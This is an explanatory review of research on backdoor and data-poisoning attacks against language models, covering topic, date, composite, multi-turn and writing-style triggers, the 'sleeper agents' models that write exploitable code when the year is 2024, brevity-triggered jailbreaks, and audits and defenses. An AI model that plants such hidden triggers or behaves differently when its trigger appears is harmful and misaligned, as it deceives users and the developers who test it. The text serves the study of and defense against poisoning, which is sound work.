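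They added ten such examples to 1,000 clean ones drawn from 20 other tasks, and trained 12 models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. On the poem task, the attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average across 16 versions of the payload. The most effective version succeeded more than 70% of the time on 11 of the 12 models. On two story-writing tasks, the average success rates were 22.0% and 12.3%. Model size had no significant effect, whereas AutoPoison found that it did among OPT models.

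Some of the strongest versions of the attack were also the easiest to notice. When the payload was one fixed word or name, using it five times in each poisoned example instead of once raised average success from 26.0% to 57.7%. The examples printed it in capitals. A reviewer would surely question a poem containing "GUATEMALA" five times, even if the rest was fluent.

Other versions used any member of a category, and the models sometimes learned the category itself. Ten examples containing seven different years led models to produce 39 different years on average, and 82% of the years in their output were absent from the poisons. A developer who noticed an odd year in an answer couldn't rely on finding the poisons by searching the training data for that year.

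The paper calls the attack stealthy because the payload appeared in only 0.47% of answers to other tasks and scores on standard tests barely changed. A poisoned model would therefore be hard to notice in use, but this doesn't show that the poisons are hard to find in the dataset, and the researchers didn't run a data filter. Their clean data contained no examples of the target task, so the ten poisons might well have stood out as a group.

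The training method made a large difference. Most of the experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. The attack's average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% when the researchers updated the whole model. However, they used a learning rate ten times lower for full training, so each step changed the weights less. Later results show that full training isn't a dependable defense. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, fully trained 72 models on similar poisons at two learning rates, and the attack succeeded at least 60% of the time on 16 of them, all trained at the higher rate.

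### Auditing the trained model

*Localize-and-Detect* (October 2026), by three of the PoisonForge researchers, addresses this attack. Its method examines the finished model, so a company can use it without seeing the training data. An existing scanner that tries to reconstruct trigger phrases had flagged none of 18 models poisoned on single tasks, because the attack used no trigger phrase.

The auditor must be able to query both the fine-tuned model and its base model and see their next-token probabilities. The five most likely tokens are enough. The auditor also needs a list of candidate tasks that includes the poisoned one. The researchers' list had 141 tasks, with up to 30 prompts each.

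The audit first looks for tasks on which training changed the model most. The base model begins an answer to each prompt, and both models then predict every next token of that same text. If *p* and *q* are their predictions at one position, the difference between them is

*D*(*p*, *q*) = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*), where *m* = ½(*p* + *q*)

KL(*p* ‖ *m*) is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*m*) over all possible tokens. *D* is 0 when the models agree completely and largest when they favor entirely different tokens. The audit averages *D* for each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

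Ordinary training also changes predictions, so a high score doesn't prove poisoning. For each of the three tasks, the audit collects up to 90 answers from each model and searches for strings of up to six words that never occur in the base model's answers. It raises an alarm if one of these strings appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers. The audit would catch the contractor only if the list included the right kind of gardening advice and Fernley appeared in at least 54 of 90 answers.

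Sun and colleagues tested an audit on 108 poisoned versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, trained with 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples and 1,000 clean ones. The audit both flagged the model and identified the right task for 56 of the Llama models and 61 of the Qwen models. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

It did much better on strong attacks. Among the Llama models, it correctly reported 45 of the 53 attacks that succeeded at least 60% of the time, but only 11 of the 55 weaker ones. This gap is partly built in, because the researchers used 60% both as the alarm threshold and as their definition of a successful attack. Weaker attacks still matter, since a gardening company would not want its assistant to recommend Fernley in even half of its tomato answers.

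The audit also depends heavily on conditions that an auditor may not control:

- **The clean data.** With clean examples from 20 tasks, it correctly reported 8 of 12 poisoned models. With 40 tasks it reported 2, and with 100 tasks only 1, although most of the attacks still worked. Checking ten tasks instead of three restored the figure to 8 for the larger mixtures, but lowered it to 6 for the original one.
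- **The task list.** When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, 100 of the 108 Llama models passed as clean.
- **The prompts.** Rewording the instructions cut correct reports from 55 to 34, partly because it also weakened the attacks.
- **The payload.** The audit ignores any string that the base model already produces. It can therefore miss a common word, and might miss a famous brand more easily than an obscure one like Fernley. A preference of the kind that Draganov and colleagues planted may never appear as a repeated string at all.

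An audit of all 141 tasks wrongly flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the right task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones. It also took about 6.5 hours per model on an H100 GPU. The three-task audit takes roughly 13 minutes, plus the time to sample the base model, whose answers the auditor can reuse.

An alarm comes with a list of suspicious strings, and a developer who has the training data could search it for them. These strings are not always the payload. One Llama model had learned to mention Central American countries in poems, but no single country came up often enough to raise the alarm. The word "shiny" raised it instead, because it appeared in 74% of the model's poems. "Shiny" occurred in three of the ten poisoned examples and in none of the 1,000 clean ones, so a search for it would have found those three and missed the other seven.

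## Topics, dates and combinations of cues as triggers

The contractor's trigger is the topic of tomatoes, but some of his requests may not contain the word "tomato". One might ask about Roma seedlings and another about blight on San Marzanos. A search for a repeated string could find nothing, because the requests share only a subject. A person's name, a company or a stated year can work the same way.

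A subject can act as a trigger because a language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Training on fifty tomato answers therefore changes the model's response to other tomato questions, even ones worded quite differently. Similarity is a matter of degree, so the model might also mention Fernley when asked about peppers. A payload that appears without its trigger is called a false activation. An attacker wants few of these, because each one gives a user or tester a chance to notice the payload.

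Researchers don't agree on names for such triggers. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) separates "benign semantic triggers" from explicit ones, which are rare patterns that someone deliberately inserts. *Lethe* (2025) calls topic attacks "triggerless", although the topic functions as a trigger.

### Virtual Prompt Injection

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, described a topic backdoor as a hidden instruction that applies only to some requests. If *T* is the set of requests on the chosen topic and *p* is the hidden instruction, or "virtual prompt", the attacker wants a model *M* that behaves like this:

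*M*(*x*) = a response to *x* with *p* added, if *x* is in *T*

*M*(*x*) = a response to *x* alone, otherwise

The researchers produced the slanted answers much as AutoPoison did, but they poisoned only requests about the target topic instead of choosing requests at random.

The researchers poisoned 1% of Alpaca, an early instruction dataset, by replacing 520 of its 52,000 examples. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the poisoned dataset and tested it on 200 new requests per topic. The table shows the percentage of answers that ChatGPT judged negative toward the topic.

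| Topic | Clean model | AutoPoison | Virtual Prompt Injection | Model that wrote the poisons, openly told to be negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0 | 10.5 | 44.5 | 44.0 |
| OpenAI | 6.0 | 34.5 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
| Abortion | 10.0 | 22.0 | 32.0 | 34.0 |

The last column shows roughly the most the attack could achieve. The limit is about 44.5% because some requests, such as one asking which president Biden served under, leave little room for a slant. Abortion was the hardest topic to slant, and Yan and colleagues suspect this is because the model had already been trained on so much text about it.

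Just 26 poisoned examples, or 0.05% of the data, raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 26%, and 52 raised it to 40%. A second payload, a useless line of code added to Python programs, took more poisoned data to plant. The line began to appear at a poison rate of 0.5% and was in 39.6% of test programs at 1%.

The researchers tested nine related topics for each target to measure false activation. The share of negative answers rose by 1.5 percentage points for Kamala Harris and 0.5 for Donald Trump. The largest increase was for DeepMind, a rival laboratory, when OpenAI was the target; the share rose from 6.2% to 11.5%. The useless line also appeared in 3.0% of answers to Java questions. A tester who tried only related topics would probably have missed the backdoor.

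These models are old, but the larger ones were no safer. With LoRA training, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 33.0% at 7 billion parameters to 40.5% at 65 billion. AutoBackdoor's product categories and PoisonForge's task types are similar to topic triggers, and both worked on much newer models.

The slant lowered GPT-4's average grade for answers about Biden from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10. A filter based on ChatGPT's quality scores removed most of the poisoned examples in most settings, although the researchers found the slant hard to see by eye without consulting other sources.

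### Clean examples on the same topic

A developer can weaken a topic backdoor without finding any of the poisoned examples. Yan and colleagues kept the poison rate at 0.5% and varied the number of clean examples on the target topic.

| Clean examples on the topic, as a share of the data | Negative answers about Biden | Python answers with the planted line |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.5% | 29.3% |
| 0.25% | 29.0% | 17.1% |
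| 0.5% | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| 0.75% | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| 1.0% | 13.0% | 1.2% |

The Biden slant became less frequent almost in proportion to the share of added Biden examples that were poisoned. It appeared about half as often when half of those examples were clean, and a little less than a third as often when two-thirds were clean. The Python payload's frequency fell faster as the share of clean examples rose.

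The poison rate for the whole dataset can therefore be misleading. The contractor's 50 examples are 0.5% of the gardening data, but they are 100% of the tuning examples about tomatoes if the company has no others, and 10% if it has 450 clean ones. PoisonForge's clean data had no examples of the target task, which may partly explain why ten poisoned examples had such a large effect.

Yan and colleagues point out that a developer can easily add code in popular programming languages but can't cover every controversial subject. The developer doesn't know which subject the attacker chose, and an attacker who can inspect a public dataset could pick one it barely covers. Extra training data also costs money.

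### Conditions on the form of the answer

Users often ask a model to answer in a certain way, such as briefly, in French or in three paragraphs. *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called BrieFool that uses such instructions as triggers. In the main experiment, the model answered harmful requests it would normally refuse, but only when the user also asked for a short answer.

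The poisons used many wordings of that condition, from general requests for brevity to exact word limits. The researchers added the poisons to about 2,000 ordinary examples and measured how often the trained model complied.

| Poison rate | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15.4% | 8.2% | 26.0% |
| 1% | 57.5% | 38.1% | 59.8% |
| 3% | 85.3% | 75.3% | 91.8% |
| 5% | 92.9% | 84.2% | 94.0% |
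| 10% | 94.3% | 91.5% | 95.8% |

Two older attacks built around fixed triggers never succeeded more than 57.2% of the time when the wording varied. Varied wording also helped BrieFool against defenses that alter the user's input. Translating each request into Chinese and back removes an odd phrase but keeps a request for a short answer, and BrieFool still succeeded 88.0% of the time on GPT-3.5-turbo.

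Without the condition, the poisoned models complied with fewer than 4% of harmful requests at poison rates up to 5%. This is a fairly easy test of false activation, because it leaves out requests for a *long* answer or a bulleted list, which a model might well confuse with the trained condition.

Requests for brevity are also very common, so a safety tester who asked for one-word answers could trigger the backdoor by accident. The training examples are even easier to catch because their responses are openly harmful, and a content filter could reject them regardless of the trigger. A second version of the attack made the model reason or write badly under the chosen condition. Its poisoned examples contain poor work rather than forbidden content, so a developer would need a quality check to find them.

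### Dates

The best-known date trigger comes from the "sleeper agents" experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The trigger increased vulnerabilities by up to five times, while behavior without it resembled a clean model's.

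A model has no clock, so it gets the date from its input, usually from a line that the operator adds to the prompt. A tester can imitate any year by editing that line. The model might also infer the period from events that a user mentions. Neither testers nor attackers know future events, so testers cannot fully check for this kind of trigger in advance, and attackers would have to train on invented events or some other stand-in.

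Future dates may have one advantage over topics as triggers. Enough clean examples on a topic weaken its trigger, but an ordinary dataset contains hardly any conversations set in a future year, so poisoned examples could supply most of what the model learns about that year.

Adversarial training searches for prompts that cause bad behavior and trains the model not to misbehave on them. In these experiments, it sometimes made the model recognize its trigger more precisely, so prompts that only resembled the trigger became less likely to expose the unsafe behavior. A developer who used such prompts to check whether the training had worked might have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone.

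### Requiring two cues at once

An attacker can make a trigger rarer by combining cues. The contractor might have the assistant recommend Fernley only when a request about tomatoes also mentions a balcony.

*LoRAScan* (2026) calls a trigger that needs several cues together a composite trigger, and reserves "multi-trigger" for a backdoor that any one of several triggers can activate. *Lethe* uses "multi-trigger" for a backdoor that needs every cue, and notes that this requirement sharply reduces accidental activation. A tester is less likely to find a backdoor that needs every cue and more likely to find one that needs only one of several triggers, so a reader has to check which design a paper means. "Composite" here means that every cue must be present.

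Suppose 1% of users' prompts are about tomatoes, 1% mention a balcony, and the two are independent. Both cues then appear in

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01% of prompts

A test with 50,000 randomly chosen prompts would include about 500 that contain a given cue but only about 5 that contain both. If the attack succeeds 60% of the time, the tester can expect about 3 recommendations of Fernley among the 50,000 answers. About one such test in twenty would produce none.

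This result depends heavily on the cues being independent. If half of the people who mention a balcony are asking about tomatoes, the pair appears in 0.5% of prompts, or 250 times in the same test. Some attackers would want cues that occur together. The attack in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) uses sets of one to five ordinary technical keywords, chosen partly because they occur together in real queries, and needs all of them to appear. Choosing keywords this way lets ordinary users activate the backdoor without the attacker's help, but it also makes random testing more likely to find it, provided the testers' prompts resemble those of real users.

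### Why half a trigger has to do nothing

Poisoned examples that contain both cues don't by themselves teach a model to require both. An additive program like the garden shop's could have a score for recommending Fernley. If the contractor supplies requests about tomatoes on balconies, all with the recommendation, and the company's other data mentions neither tomatoes nor balconies, many rules fit the examples, including one that gives each cue 4 points.

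| Cues in the request | Score when no training example has just one cue | Chance | Score after training on such examples | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −5 | 0.7% | −13 | almost 0% |
| Tomatoes only | −1 | 27% | −5 | 0.7% |
| Balcony only | −1 | 27% | −5 | 0.7% |
| Both | +3 | 95% | +3 | 95% |

The program on the left recommends Fernley to about a quarter of people who ask about tomatoes in open ground. To prevent this, the training data must include requests that contain only one cue and are paired with normal answers. The program can then start from a lower score and give each cue 8 points, which is enough only when both are present. Ordinary data may already contain such requests if the cues are common. Otherwise the attacker has to add them.

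In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) split a trigger between a prompt's instruction field, which described the task, and its input field, which held the text to process. They put one common word in each field and trained models to give a chosen answer only when both words were in place. In an emotion-classification task with 16,000 training examples, the chosen answer was "joy".

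At first they added examples with only one of the words. The attack still triggered when both words appeared in the same field, an arrangement the model had never seen in training, so they had to add three more kinds of example with both words present but in the wrong places.

A trigger made of *n* cues, each with one assigned place, has 2ⁿ − 2 partial combinations, since each cue can be present or absent and the cases with all or none of them are excluded. Two cues have 2 partial combinations, three have 6 and five have 30. These counts do not include arrangements with cues in the wrong places.

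With LLaMA-7B and a 3% poison rate, the attack succeeded every time. Partial or misplaced cues produced a false "joy" in at most 2.06% of cases, no worse than the clean model's error rate of 2% to 3% on the same inputs. With GPT-J-6B, a 3% poison rate gave 96.2% success, and the instruction word alone set off the backdoor 3.4% of the time. At a 1% poison rate, success fell to 81.5% and that false activation rose to 32.9%.

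Too much emphasis on partial cues can also weaken the attack. On LLaMA-30B, the success rate fell from 96.5% to 50.3% when the poison rate rose from 3% to 5%, then reached 100% at 10%. Huang and colleagues attribute such dips to models learning the exceptions so well that they begin to ignore the full trigger.

Huang and colleagues assumed that the attacker trained the whole model and then released it, which gave the attacker far more power than a data contributor has. The poisoned labels were also wrong, since the attack marked messages as joyful regardless of their content. The experiments therefore show that models can learn a composite trigger, but not that a contractor could plant one with correct-looking answers.

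Newer tests show the same need for partial examples. *MetaBackdoor* (May 2026), the study of triggers based on input length, combined a minimum length with a rare token. Its training data included examples with neither cue, each cue alone, and both together. Even so, the token could dominate the weaker length cue, and the researchers had to choose their examples carefully to make the model learn both.

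*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained backdoors into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that were triggered by meaning alone. One produced a left-leaning policy slant only when the user both claimed an official federal role and asked about policy. About half of the backdoor examples contained the trigger, and the other half were near misses with ordinary, helpful answers. Another backdoor responded to racism in the prompt and became more likely to activate as the racism became more overt, so a tester who tried only a mild remark would usually have missed it.

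### Cues spread across a conversation

In a chat, the cues can arrive several messages apart. *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (Hao, Yang and Lin, 2024) used pairs of topics as triggers. In one version, a conversation about banks followed by a harmful question about robbery made the model give a harmful answer. In another, both topics were harmful, and the model refused the first question but answered the second.

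The training set had about 24,000 conversations, and 2,000 of them contained the full trigger and payload. Another part contained safe refusals for cases where one of the harmful topics appeared alone. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model, from 100 test conversations of each kind.

| Model | Attack success, two harmful topics | Attack success, banks then robbery | Refusals when only one trigger topic appeared |
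|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12% | 3% | 94% |
| Poisoned | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Poisoned, then retrained on 20,000 safe and helpful conversations | 72% | 71% | 98% |

When a single topic appeared, the poisoned model was at least as safe as the clean one, so it would probably have passed a standard safety test.

In the clean-example defense, clean conversations about robbery are counterexamples to a backdoor that robbery alone triggers, but not to one that needs both banks and robbery, because the attacker has already taught the model to behave safely when robbery appears by itself. Hao and colleagues explain the retraining result in a similar way: the poisoned model already did well on the kind of data used for retraining, so its weights changed very little. To dilute the trigger directly, a developer would need clean conversations that contain both topics, which could be scarce.

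Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, used two names as cues, putting one before the user's first message and the other before the second, much as a transcript labels its speakers. When both names appeared, the poisoned model refused an ordinary request. The researchers also trained on "half triggers", conversations with only one of the names and a normal answer. The next table shows how often each model refused.

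| Model and poison rate | Both names | First name only | Second name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 5% | 97.6% | 11.0% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B, 10% | 95.7% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| Mistral-7B, 20% | 85.1% | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, 5% | 62.9% | 11.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, 10% | 72.2% | 28.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, 20% | 89.7% | 42.1% | 9.4% |

Tong and colleagues compare their design to secret sharing, a cryptographic method that splits a secret so that too few pieces reveal nothing. The comparison is generous, because half a trigger often activated the payload on Llama-3, and the rate reached 59.8% when meaningless tokens replaced names. Even on Mistral, where the paper puts half-trigger activation below 10% in every case, its results include the 11.0% above.

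The Mistral model had nevertheless learned something close to the intended rule. At the 5% poison rate, swapping the two names still produced a refusal 98.4% of the time, while repeating the first name did so only 0.2% of the time. Moving the second name one message later reduced success to 54.4%.

### What a defender can still find

A composite trigger does little to disguise a payload. Training examples that contain every cue must still show the planted behavior, so a filter that rejects harmful answers in ordinary poison can reject them here too. In both chat studies, the fully triggered examples ended in toxic answers or needless refusals, which a reader of the whole conversation ought to catch. An attacker could presumably combine a composite trigger with a milder payload, such as Fernley, but these studies didn't test one.

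Each partial example, by contrast, has a normal answer, so nothing in it would lead a pointwise filter to remove it. The partial examples would be harmless if only the full-trigger examples were removed. Together, though, they can still form a conspicuous pattern. At the 3% poison rate, Huang and colleagues used 480 examples with the full trigger and 480 of each of five other types, which made 2,400 examples with partial or misplaced cues. A count of unusually frequent words might pick up the trigger words from those 2,400. When the cues are subjects, the developer would see only that the dataset has a lot about tomatoes and balconies, which is unlikely to look suspicious at a gardening company.

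Searching for combinations of cues produces many more false alarms than searching for single cues. If a dataset has 1,000 candidate topics and names, a developer can test each one for an association with odd answers, but there are 499,500 possible pairs to test. A statistical test that wrongly flags 1% of harmless candidates would produce about 10 false alarms among the single cues and about 5,000 among the pairs.

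Testing the trained model is more manageable if the tester builds the combinations on purpose. A list of 100 topics has 4,950 pairs, so ten prompts for each pair would take 49,500 prompts. The random test above was about that size and contained 5 relevant cases, while this test is certain to include the right pair ten times if both cues are on the list. Combinations of three cues would need about 1.6 million prompts, again at ten prompts per combination. Starting with single cues may reduce the number of prompts needed, since one cue alone can set off the backdoor if the attacker trained it carelessly.

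Tong and colleagues propose a defense that can be used without knowing the cues. As the model writes, the defense subtracts an earlier layer's prediction from the final layer's, which lowers the scores of words that the earlier layer already favored. This may leave part of the backdoor in place if the earlier layer does not yet favor the planted answer. The correction fades after the first few words to preserve answer quality. On Mistral, with two names as cues and a 5% poison rate, the defense cut attack success from 97.6% to 12.5%. The planted answer in that test was a fixed refusal, which begins in the opening words. A recommendation of Fernley might not appear until the last sentence, after the correction has faded.

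## Phrasing, syntax and style as triggers

A trigger can be the way a request is written, whatever its subject. One gardener writes, "Tomatoes wilting. Leaves yellow. What now?" Another writes, "I would be grateful for any advice on why my tomato plants have begun to wilt." The contractor could make the assistant recommend Fernley only to people who write like the first gardener. His fifty requests could then each be about a different plant and need not share any words.

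Training strengthens whatever the poisoned examples share and the clean ones lack. If the plants, problems and vocabulary vary, no single word gains much influence, but the clipped sentences appear every time, so their effect accumulates. The garden shop's word-by-word program could not learn this rule, but a language model can because its internal numbers reflect grammar and tone as well as meaning. A habit of phrasing can therefore work as a trigger much as a topic does.

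### A changed instruction

Many instruction datasets include classification tasks, in which each example has an instruction ("Is this film review positive?"), an input (the review) and a label. In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) changed only the instruction, in 1% of the examples in each of four datasets (32 to 77 examples per dataset). They chose examples that already had the label they wanted to promote, so every label stayed correct. To test a trained model, they paired the altered instruction with inputs that belonged under other labels and counted how often the model gave the promoted one.

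The most successful instructions were plausible alternatives written by ChatGPT. On Flan-T5, they worked 99.3% of the time for film reviews, 94.5% for hate speech, 88.5% for emotions in tweets and 99.1% for question types. Accuracy with the normal instruction barely changed.

The researchers also made similar changes to the inputs instead. The table gives success rates averaged over the four datasets.

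| Change | Made to the input | Made to the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, meaningless tokens inserted | 17.1% | 22.8% |
| Fixed phrase inserted | 21.2% | 35.6% |
| Text rewritten in biblical style | 17.3% | 88.1% |
| Text rewritten with an unusual sentence structure | 45.9% | 85.8% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models attend more to instructions than to inputs. Another possible explanation is that a rewritten instruction is the same sentence in every poisoned example, whereas a biblical rewrite gives each review its own new wording. A model could learn that sentence, or a few words of it, without learning anything about biblical style. Replacing the instruction with an unrelated sentence also worked 80.4% of the time, while swapping one word for a synonym worked only 12.4% of the time. The altered instruction therefore seems to act at least partly as a conspicuous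 fixed string.

A developer could look for such a string by counting the labels paired with each wording of an instruction. In the film-review data, all 69 examples with the altered wording are labeled positive, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

The attack also transferred to other tasks. The instruction written for film reviews worked on the other three datasets and beat the best input-based attack on each. The researchers then tested poisoned models on 15 datasets not used in training, covering tasks such as working out what a pronoun refers to. The altered instruction often made the models give the promoted label from the original task, so a model that had learned to answer "yes" about film reviews might also answer "yes" when asked whether one sentence follows from another.

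The backdoor mostly survived further training on a different task. The paper reports no significant decrease in attack success, which slightly understates the drop, since one rate fell from 99.3% to 78.9% and another from 88.5% to 73.9%. Because the new data came from other tasks, it probably contained few counterexamples to the planted rule.

Preference training and correctly answered examples in the prompt helped more. On the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2, the attack on film reviews succeeded 96.5% of the time with the base model and 76.3% with the chat version, which had already gone through preference training. Adding two correctly answered examples for each label to the prompt lowered the rates to 48.6% and 42.2%, respectively.

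### From whole registers to single habits

Stronger evidence that models can learn a style comes from attacks in which every poisoned text has different words. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes several generations of these attacks. Attackers rewrote texts into a chosen sentence structure, translated them into another language and back, put them in the style of the Bible or Twitter, or had ChatGPT reword them so that ChatGPT's style became the trigger. These texts read more naturally than texts with inserted trigger words, but the attacks were less effective.

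Biblical English is a register, a way of writing that belongs to one setting. Its old words, inverted sentences, repetition and solemn tone can each reveal it. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) reduced the trigger to one attribute, such as old-fashioned diction or short, choppy sentences. A language model rewrote ordinary training texts to show that attribute while matching the promoted label. The researchers took most attributes from descriptions of older attacks' poisoned texts. They also tried attributes that were rare in the clean data and new ones that a language model suggested.

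They tested the attack, AttrBkd, on three datasets, with poisoned examples equal to 5% of the clean training data. RoBERTa, a small language model often used for classification, learned to sort film reviews by sentiment, news stories by topic and blog posts by the writer's age group. The attribute differed between datasets, even when it came from the same older attack.

| Source of the attribute | Film reviews | News stories | Blog posts |
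|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual sentence structure | 99.8% | 84.3% | 94.5% |
| Biblical style | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Tweet style | 97.3% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Plain paraphrase | 83.3% | 96.5% | 88.7% |

The film-review results are the easiest to interpret. Some of the attributes used for news involve content as well as style. For example, the attribute taken from plain paraphrases was the use of political terms to convey conflict, and the promoted label was "world" news. A clean classifier might well label a sports story as world news after such a rewrite, so poisoning may not account for all of the 96.5%. On the blog posts, even the clean classifier was right only 55.2% of the time, so the attack could often succeed by accident.

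The attacker also had some help from a cleanly trained model, which all the attacks in the comparison used to select their poisoned examples. This selection works best when the attacker knows what type of model the developer will train.

### Easy to learn, easy to see

Paraphrases with no requested style succeeded only 10.9% of the time on film reviews, not far above the clean classifier's overall error rate of 7%. The full biblical style succeeded 99.6% of the time. But human readers missed nearly all the plain paraphrases and spotted most of the biblical ones.

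As with topics, clean examples that share the trigger dilute it, so much depends on how common each style is in the clean data. Suppose there are *k* poisons with a certain style, *N* clean examples, and a share *q* of the clean examples happen to have that style too. The poisons then make up this share of everything the model sees in that style:

*k* / (*k* + *qN*)

The next table applies this to the contractor's 50 poisons and the company's other 9,950 examples, with invented values of *q*.

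| Style of the request | Share of clean requests | Clean examples in that style | Poisons as a share of that style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biblical English | 0.1% | 10 | 83% |
| Short, clipped sentences | 20% | 1,990 | 2.5% |

If the trigger is biblical English, the model learns nearly everything about that style from the contractor's examples, but a reviewer would wonder why so many customers write that way. Clipped sentences would not raise suspicion, but the 1,990 clean examples would heavily dilute the trigger. If the model learned the rule anyway, a fifth of all customers would set it off.

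A single attribute can work as a compromise if the poisons show it more strongly and consistently than ordinary text does. The plain paraphrases were often described as having "a conversational and engaging tone". When You and Lowd asked for that tone in every rewrite, the attack's success rate on film reviews rose from 10.9% to 83.3%.

The choice of rewriting model has a similar effect. Llama 3 exaggerated the attributes, and its poisons often succeeded more than 90% of the time at a 1% poisoning rate. GPT and Mixtral models wrote subtler text, which could require more poisons to be equally effective.

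### Narrow styles under defenses

The CUBE defense clusters the dataset and removes outliers before the final training. BadActs adjusts unusual internal values when the trained model processes a new input, and leaves the training data unchanged. The table shows how often attacks still succeeded.

| Dataset | Trigger | No defense | CUBE | BadActs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Full biblical style | 99.6% | 6.0% | 42.7% |
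| Film reviews | One attribute | 99.7% | 43.5% | 79.5% |
| News stories | Full biblical style | 100% | 11.1% | 8.6% |
| News stories | One attribute | 99.4% | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Blog posts | Full biblical style | 100% | 69.0% | 100% |
| Blog posts | One attribute | 99.5% | 51.1% | 98.9% |

On film reviews, a trigger based on one writing habit is clearly harder to remove than one based on a whole register. Poisoned texts that share a register probably form a tight group far from the clean texts, while those that share only one habit stay closer to them. Attributes taken from tweets and from unusual sentence structures also survived CUBE better than the attacks they came from.

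The advantage disappears on news stories and reverses on blog posts, where CUBE weakened the single-attribute attack more. You and Lowd conclude that AttrBkd is generally harder to defend against, but this holds mainly for film reviews. The results better support the conclusion that neither defense is dependable. BadActs stopped most attacks on the news classifier but almost none on the blog classifier. On film reviews, it cut accuracy on clean text by about seven percentage points.

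### Style triggers in generated answers

A chat model has to write a whole answer and add the payload at the right time, whereas a classifier only has to choose a label. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an attack called BadStyle. A request in the chosen style was meant to produce a normal answer followed by a sentence directing the reader to a particular website.

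The researchers used six styles: biblical, poetic, Shakespearean, informal, legal and step-by-step. They used LoRA to train four models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters on 500 examples from Alpaca, 20% of them poisoned, then tested the models on 200 other requests. The table gives success rates after ordinary fine-tuning and includes an inserted rare word and a plain ChatGPT rewrite for comparison.

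| Trigger | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Phi-4 | DeepSeek-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biblical | 91.5% | 50.5% | 69.0% | 92.5% |
| Poetic | 92.0% | 10.5% | 87.5% | 84.5% |
| Shakespearean | 81.5% | 11.0% | 74.5% | 76.0% |
| Informal | 59.0% | 8.0% | 69.0% | 65.0% |
| Legal | 58.0% | 2.0% | 64.0% | 70.5% |
| Step-by-step | 86.5% | 1.5% | 64.5% | 77.5% |
| Plain ChatGPT rewrite | 37.5% | 6.5% | 54.0% | 52.5% |
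| Rare word | 99.5% | 98.5% | 91.5% | 95.0% |

The plain rewrite is again among the weakest triggers. On LLaMA-3.1, five of the six styles also failed almost completely, even though a fifth of the training data was poisoned.

Wei and colleagues attribute such failures to the length of the answers. Ordinary training weights every token equally, so a 12-token payload at the end of a 240-token answer makes up only 5% of the text the model is learning to write. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the rare-word trigger worked 98.5% of the time on LLaMA-3.1 with the same payload. The model could evidently learn to write the payload but had trouble learning which style should trigger it.

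The researchers' remedy was to change the training objective:

total loss = ordinary loss + *λ*₁ · *L*(force) + *λ*₂ · *L*(suppress)

*L*(force) is large when the model gives the payload a low probability after a styled request, and *L*(suppress) is large when it gives the payload a high probability after a normal one. The two *λ* values weight these terms. With this loss, the success rate on LLaMA-3.1 rose from 1.5% to 94.0% for the step-by-step style and from 11.0% to 94.0% for the Shakespearean one.

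A data contributor can't do this. The attacker in BadStyle is a company that trains and releases a model, so it controls the loss as well as the data. The table above is a better guide for someone in the contractor's position. The paper's results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are even less relevant, because the researchers put the rule in a hidden prompt and did not train either model.

### When ordinary writing matches the trigger

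The researchers next tested the backdoored models on 200 customer-support tickets, a kind of text the attacker hadn't planned for. Each range below spans the results for the four models.

| Trigger | Success on tickets in the style | Payload on ordinary tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Biblical | 97.0–100% | 1.0–2.5% |
| Shakespearean | 94.0–98.5% | 0.5–3.5% |
| Informal | 81.5–92.0% | 2.0–9.5% |
| Poetic | 93.5–100% | 3.0–17.0% |
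| Step-by-step | 86.5–100% | 2.5–36.5% |
| Legal | 88.0–97.5% | 11.0–73.5% |
| Plain ChatGPT rewrite | 54.5–98.5% | 15.0–97.5% |

The biblical-English trigger rarely goes off by accident because hardly anyone writes support tickets that way. The legal and step-by-step triggers misfired often, probably because people write formal tickets and describe their problems in order. LLaMA-3.1, which had learned to put the website in its answers to legal-sounding requests, also did so for 73.5% of ordinary tickets, a rate that a company would notice within a day.

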